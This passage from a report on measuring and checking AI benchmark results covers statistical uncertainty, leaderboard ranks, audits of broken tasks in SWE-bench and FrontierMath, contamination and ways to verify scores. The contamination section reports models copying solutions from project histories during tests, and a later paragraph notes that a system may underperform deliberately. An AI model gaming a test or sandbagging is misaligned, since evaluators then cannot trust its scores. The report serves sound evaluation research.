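With four observations, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the mean instead of 1.96. A's interval runs from 0.10 to beyond 1, so it excludes almost no possible values. B's standard error is small because its four averages are similar, but four families are too few to show that B would do equally well on other kinds of task.

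Unlimited testing within the same four families would reduce A's standard error only from 0.158 to 0.157. Using sixteen families that varied as much as these four would reduce it to 0.079. Even the 0.158 figure is valid only if the families were drawn at random, and publishers seldom choose them that way. A narrow interval for a fixed battery is therefore weak evidence of general ability, because it leaves out the differences between the tested kinds of task and all the others.

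The same choice affects reliability, which here means the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the test-takers. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, found a reliability of 0.893 when it treated the essay tasks as fixed and 0.773 when it treated them as a random sample, using the same data. Reliability estimates based on a few benchmarks can be very imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) treated four benchmarks and four harnesses as random samples and found a reliability of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

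Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nearly 30,000 runs on nine agent benchmarks. Within one benchmark, they define the reliability of a ranking of models as

$$R=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MH}^2}{n_H}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T\,n_H}}$$

The first variance measures lasting differences between models. The next two measure how much a model's relative standing depends on the task (*T*) and on the harness (*H*), and the last covers the remaining variation. Adding tasks reduces every source of error except the harness term. Hardy and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

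For a ranking across varied tasks, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. These figures are rough because most of the benchmarks had results from only two harnesses. They apply to claims about the underlying models, whereas rankings of fixed combinations of model and harness had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99.

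### Reading an interval on Epoch's index

In a table with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an index value of 154.0 and an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If this is a 90% interval, like those from Epoch AI's current Bayesian fit, Gemini 3 Pro's value has a 90% probability of lying in that range, given the scores and the fit's assumptions. Since GPT-5 is fixed at 150, the corresponding interval for Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 is 1.5 to 8.4 points.

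The two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no intervals only because they set the scale. A version of Gemini 1.5 Flash has the same value as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0, with an interval from 118.6 to 132.2. If Epoch AI had chosen that version as an anchor instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it would have no interval and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have one.

GPT-5.2 has a value of 152.0 and an interval from 149.0 to 157.0, which overlaps with Gemini 3 Pro's. The overlap does not show whether Gemini 3 Pro is ahead, because the two values share some errors, such as an error in the estimated difficulty of a benchmark that both models took. A reader would need the interval for the difference between the two values, which Epoch AI could calculate from the same fit.

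### Uncertain ranks and records

A leaderboard with 20 systems has 190 pairs to compare, so some differences will look significant by chance. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs, allowing a 5% risk of error in each test. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%. Among six real models tested on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it.

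*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) uses corrected comparisons of this kind to calculate an interval for a model's rank. Suppose that, of ten models, two are significantly better than model X and five are significantly worse. The interval for X's rank is then third to fifth. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that an interval for one chosen model requires only the comparisons with that model, while intervals meant to be correct for all models at once require comparisons between every pair. Intervals for all models at once are usually wider.

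More data cannot remove all the variation in a system's rank across tasks. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) distinguishes this variation from uncertainty about the system's average performance. In the two-system example, A ranks first in two families and second in the other two, and testing more tasks might only confirm those ranks.

A record score is also biased upward because it is the highest of many. Suppose ten systems all have a true index of 0.600 and a standard error of 0.020. If their errors are independent, the best score will average about 0.631. If the systems attempt the same tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.3, the best score will average about 0.626. Retesting the top system on new tasks gives an estimate without this bias, provided the evaluator reports the new score even if it is lower.

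## Checking a published index value

A published index value can be wrong even if the publisher is honest. Someone may have added up the scores incorrectly, written a faulty answer key or tested a different model from the one on sale. An outsider can look for such errors in six steps.

| Step | Evidence needed | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the index | Every component score, weight and normalisation constant | Wrong sums, undeclared weights |
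| Rerun a sample of tasks | The tasks, the harness code, access to the model, results for each task | False or unrepeatable results |
| Audit tasks and graders | The tasks, answer keys, grading code and systems' attempts | Impossible tasks, wrong keys, graders that accept bad work |
| Test for leaked items | Access to the model, new tasks of the same kind | Scores raised by memory |
| Confirm the conditions | Model version, settings, logs and costs | A different model, an undeclared budget or harness |
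| Predict outside results | Results on work that is not in the battery | An index that measures something other than its name suggests |

A value can pass the first steps and still mislead, since a correctly calculated average of faulty scores is also faulty.

### Recomputing the index and rerunning tasks

Anyone can recompute a weighted average from its component scores and weights. Suppose the publisher in the two-system example had reported 0.62 for A. The family scores give 0.600, and rounding to two decimal places could explain a gap of at most 0.01, so the publisher must have made a mistake or used other weights.

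To check a value from an index that fits all models at once, such as Epoch's, the reader needs the whole table of scores and the fitting code. Checking a rating on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, likewise requires all the votes and the ranking code. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. In its September 2025 policy, the site, then called LMArena, said that anyone could audit the leaderboard because its ranking code and a fraction of its data were public. With a fraction of the data, outsiders can test the method but can't reproduce the exact ratings.

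In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined the public data with records they collected themselves and found a problem that recalculation alone would have missed. The site's code listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of its 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons. Ratings for those 205 are less reliable because the Bradley–Terry method needs enough comparisons to link old and new models.

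Rerunning tasks can expose false results. If 5% of a publisher's claimed passes are false and the system behaves the same way every time, a random sample of 60 claimed passes has a 95% chance of including at least one false one. Most AI models vary from run to run, so one failed rerun proves little, and an outside checker has to compare success rates. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the success rate is about 5 points, so the comparison would reveal a score that is 20 points too high but could easily miss one that is 5 points too high.

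A rerun is possible only if the publisher describes the test in detail. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) does this well, giving the full prompt, a link to the code and the version of each software library. A model may use up to 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per problem, but once it has used 660,000, it must submit an answer in its next message. Each piece of code it runs has 30 seconds to finish.

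Independent organisations also rerun whole benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety, for example, tests every model on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro with the same set-up (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). This removes differences between developers' test conditions, but any faulty tasks remain.

### Audits of tasks and graders

Three audits in 2026 found many faults in well-known benchmarks.

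| Benchmark | Tasks under close review | Faulty tasks | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 of 350 | 147 | 42% |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required specific details that a correct repair didn't need, such as a function name that the description didn't mention. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For one problem, the tests covered all three faults that the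 original repair had fixed, but the description covered only one. All 138 problems had passed a 2024 screening in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, and the other 362 problems may contain more faults. The audit also left out problems that the model passed every time, which made it hard to find tests that accept wrong repairs, because a model will tend to pass those every time. Such tests may be common, since the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests.

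OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. AI agents then inspected and ran the code for each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement, which identified 200 broken tasks. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and together found 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

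OpenAI has an interest in finding faults that lower its own models' scores, so independent results are useful. In the LessWrong forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider reports auditing the full set and finding 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's higher figures include tasks whose main fault is a weak test that lets incomplete work pass. Without those, its two reviews give 23% and 25%, close to the top of the outsider's range.

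A small quality check can greatly underestimate a benchmark's error rate, as happened with FrontierMath. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Human reviewers may have missed so many errors because reading the author's solution is much quicker than solving the problem from scratch, which takes hours or days.

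Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose on the corrected version, while the rankings stayed similar. The faults had therefore made the models look weaker at mathematics than they were.

### What faulty tasks do to the ceiling

Suppose a share *b* of tasks rejects every correct answer, and a share *c* accepts any answer at all. If a system can solve a share *p* of the remaining tasks, its expected score is

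$$x = c + (1-b-c)\,p$$

A perfect system scores 1 − *b*, and a useless one scores *c*. If all 82 flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified rejected every correct repair and the others were sound, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time, 80.9%, would then mean solving 97% of the sound problems. Epoch's statistical model assumes that scores can approach 100%, so it would use the log-odds of 80.9%, which are 1.4, instead of the log-odds of 97%, which are 3.4. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, that difference corresponds to about 9 index points.

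For a weighted index, the ceiling is 1 minus the weighted sum of the *b* values. If a benchmark has a weight of 25% and 30% of its tasks are impossible, no system can score above 0.925. Impossible tasks also reduce their benchmark's influence on the index. Suppose the scores in the original table of the two-system example were the true success rates, but 30% of the coding tasks rejected every answer. A's coding score would fall from 0.90 to 0.63 and B's from 0.60 to 0.42. The indices would be 0.5325 and 0.53, so A's lead would shrink from 0.025 to 0.0025.

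Real ceilings are less strict than this. If 30% of SWE-bench Pro were impossible, no model could score above 70%, but the best pass rate was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The engineers considered only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks they called broken. Weak tests were the main fault in about 69 tasks, so they can explain about that many of these passes. The other 36 or more must be on tasks with a different main fault. Either the model guessed or remembered requirements that the instructions left out, or the engineers judged some of these tasks too harshly.

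### Tests for leaked items

A model that saw a task and its solution during training may pass by recalling them. To test for this in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem. GPT-5 had the official fix and 15 turns to get the other model to produce details of it. Another model rated how much the answers revealed, and a further one checked in the strongest cases that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's ID.

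This test can show that a leak exists but not how much it raised the score, because a model might also have solved the task without remembering it. Failure to extract an answer also doesn't prove that the model never saw it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is better evidence of an effect on scores. In one of these tasks, the hidden tests required an option named "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from a later version of the software.

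Evaluators can estimate the effect of contamination by comparing scores on old tasks with scores on new ones of equal difficulty. If a system can solve 60% of the tasks and remembers the answers to a random 10%, its score rises to 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.64. A rise this small is hard to detect, because with 400 old and 400 new tasks, chance alone can produce a gap of almost 7 points. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites larger effects, with significant drops in performance on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, and gives contamination as the likely cause. It recommends holding some tasks back and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers filter the test files out of their training data.

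A model can also find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because some models copied solutions from the software projects' histories. A record of the model's actions would reveal this copying, but questioning the model about its training would not.

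### Which model ran, and under what conditions

When OpenAI announced o3 and o3-mini, it gave two FrontierMath scores for each model, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI reported that its own test of o3-mini at the high setting gave 11%. The commenter did not know what produced the higher scores, but suggested that OpenAI might have used extra computation, tools or a majority vote over many attempts. If both companies' tests covered about 300 problems, chance would very rarely produce a gap as large as that between 11% and 25%.

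OpenAI's higher figure may have been accurate, but customers had no known way to get that performance from the model. To confirm the test conditions, an outsider needs the exact model version, the number of attempts, the limits and the logs. Even the version can be uncertain. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the model on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard was the one developers offered to customers.

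### Selective reporting

A developer can also mislead by publishing only some of its results, even if they are all correct. If A's developer published only the coding and maths scores, A would average 0.85 instead of 0.60. Epoch AI limits this kind of selection in its index by running its own tests. Those tests don't help when a developer tunes a model for the benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its index then overestimates the model's capability.

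A company can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies do this privately. Meta had 27 unreleased versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it launched Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

To measure the benefit of submitting several versions and keeping the best, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and a company that kept only the better copy would have gained from luck. With the same margins, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score a little over 20 points too high. Two different versions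 of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, so the experiment is better evidence. Several of them disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Arena replied that the bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. It promised to label the released model's rating as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes, if the company tested more than ten versions in parallel. New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but only if the old votes no longer count. Adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones would only halve that part. New votes also can't correct for a company choosing the version that Arena's visitors like best, which may not be the best for other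 uses.

Arena also said that it publishes a score only for the version a company releases. Willison objects that this policy lets a company choose the highest-scoring version and leave the other scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, which would let readers adjust for the number of attempts.

### Who can see a private test

FrontierMath's problems are almost all private, but OpenAI, whose models are tested on them, has access to many. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. OpenAI has the solutions to all but 50, for which it receives only the problem statements. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

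Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only after the benchmark's launch, shortly before the announcement of o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. Epoch AI has said that it should have communicated more transparently.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained a model on the problems. But access can help a company even without training, for example if it uses the benchmark to choose between versions of a model. The 50 withheld solutions provide a weak check, because an OpenAI model with an unfair advantage should do relatively worse on those problems than other companies' models do. If a model solves about half the problems, though, its scores on 50 withheld problems and 250 others can differ by 15 points through chance alone. Withholding a solution also doesn't stop a company from paying mathematicians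 to solve the problem.

Testing a model on private tasks makes them less private when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives the questions and can store them. Singh and colleagues tested how much such data can help by training models on conversations from Chatbot Arena. Increasing the share of these conversations in the training examples from zero to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks.

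Keeping benchmark problems secret makes leaks less likely, but it also stops outsiders from finding errors. SWE-bench Verified was public, so models could learn its answers, but METR and OpenAI could inspect its tests. FrontierMath's problems were harder to leak, and its errors went uncorrected for 19 months. Epoch AI has made 12 problems public, which show readers the format but are too few for a meaningful audit. Even if an outsider checked 12 randomly chosen problems and found no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of faulty problems in the whole set would still be 22%.

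A reasonable compromise is to publish a random sample of the tasks, give an independent auditor access to the rest, and release them all when the benchmark is retired. The auditor should have no financial tie to the companies under test. This costs more than either full secrecy or full publication, because someone has to pay the auditor and keep writing new tasks.

### Committing to a specification before testing

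A publisher can release a hash of the specification before testing to show, without revealing private tasks, that it didn't choose the weights or pass mark to suit the results. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 256 bits. Changing a single letter produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same hash.

The publisher puts the task list, weights, budget and grading rules in one file and adds a long random number, so that nobody can work out the contents by hashing likely versions. It publishes the file's hash before testing and the file itself afterwards. Anyone can then hash the file and check that the result matches the published hash.

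If the tasks must stay private, the publisher can hash each one separately, combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that a particular task was on a list of 400, the publisher has to show only that task and nine hashes. If the publisher changed 5% of the list, an auditor who requests 60 tasks at random again has about a 95% chance of catching at least one change.

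These methods require almost no resources, but a publisher could run the tests before publishing the hash. It could also commit to ten specifications and reveal only the one with the most flattering result. Testing models released after the commitment prevents the first practice. A public register of all commitments would expose the second, much as clinical trial registers help readers find studies whose results were never published.

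### Proof that a model produced a score

A hash of a model's weights (its parameters) can also identify which model is being tested. But developers seldom release the weights of their best models, so outsiders can't run the model to confirm its answers. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, lets them check the answers without seeing the weights. The developer publishes the hash, runs the model and produces a proof that the weights matching the hash produced a given answer to a given question. Anyone can check the proof quickly. If the proof also covers the grading program, it can confirm the score.

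Producing such proofs takes far more computation than running the model. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues reported needing up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, one proof for each of 400 tasks would take 100 hours. The strongest models are much larger, and an agent may call its model hundreds of times in one task. The proof also doesn't cover the websites and other outside tools the agent uses.

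Hardware can provide similar evidence with much less computation, and the model usually runs at close to its normal speed. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor hashes the program and the model, then signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor checks the signature to learn which software ran. This method could also keep FrontierMath's problems hidden from the developer and the model's weights hidden from Epoch AI. But everyone has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into these protected areas.

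Both methods can catch a developer who tests one model under another's name. They can't show that customers receive the same model, unless the developer provides the same proof in everyday use. They also can't detect a wrong answer key or a leaked task, or show that the tasks were well chosen. A system may also perform below its ability, deliberately or because the set-up did not suit it, so a sound score is evidence of at least that much ability under the tested conditions.

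### Whether the index predicts anything else

Evaluators need evidence from outside the battery to find out whether its tasks were well chosen, and many benchmark papers offer little. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues describe a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They report that 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. The standard was lenient, since a paper could qualify by suggesting that its design better captured what users want. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

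The exact percentages are uncertain because reviewers often had to use their judgement. When two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including many of the tests in current indices.

One way to test a benchmark is to check which others it agrees with. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. Two reasoning tests, for example, should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Among the 17 capability benchmarks, tests of the same concept often agreed no more closely than tests of different concepts. A publisher who gives reasoning and knowledge separate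 weights may therefore be counting nearly the same thing twice.

Part of this similarity probably comes from the models' wide range of sizes, from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters where the size is known. The results for single benchmarks are harder to explain by size. BBQ-accuracy is supposed to measure social bias, but its ranking of the models is closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Desai and colleagues also found cases where the format of a test, such as multiple choice, mattered more than its subject.

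A stricter check is to predict results that were not used to build the index. Kearns estimated models' abilities from some tests and used those estimates to predict scores on others. A statistical model that separated size from ability predicted these scores better than one that did not. ADeLe's predictions for new benchmarks are a similar check, made question by question.

The publisher of an index can record its predictions before the outside results exist, then compare their accuracy with that of predictions from release date alone. Newer models are better at most things, so an index adds information beyond release date only if it predicts differences in results between models released at about the same time.
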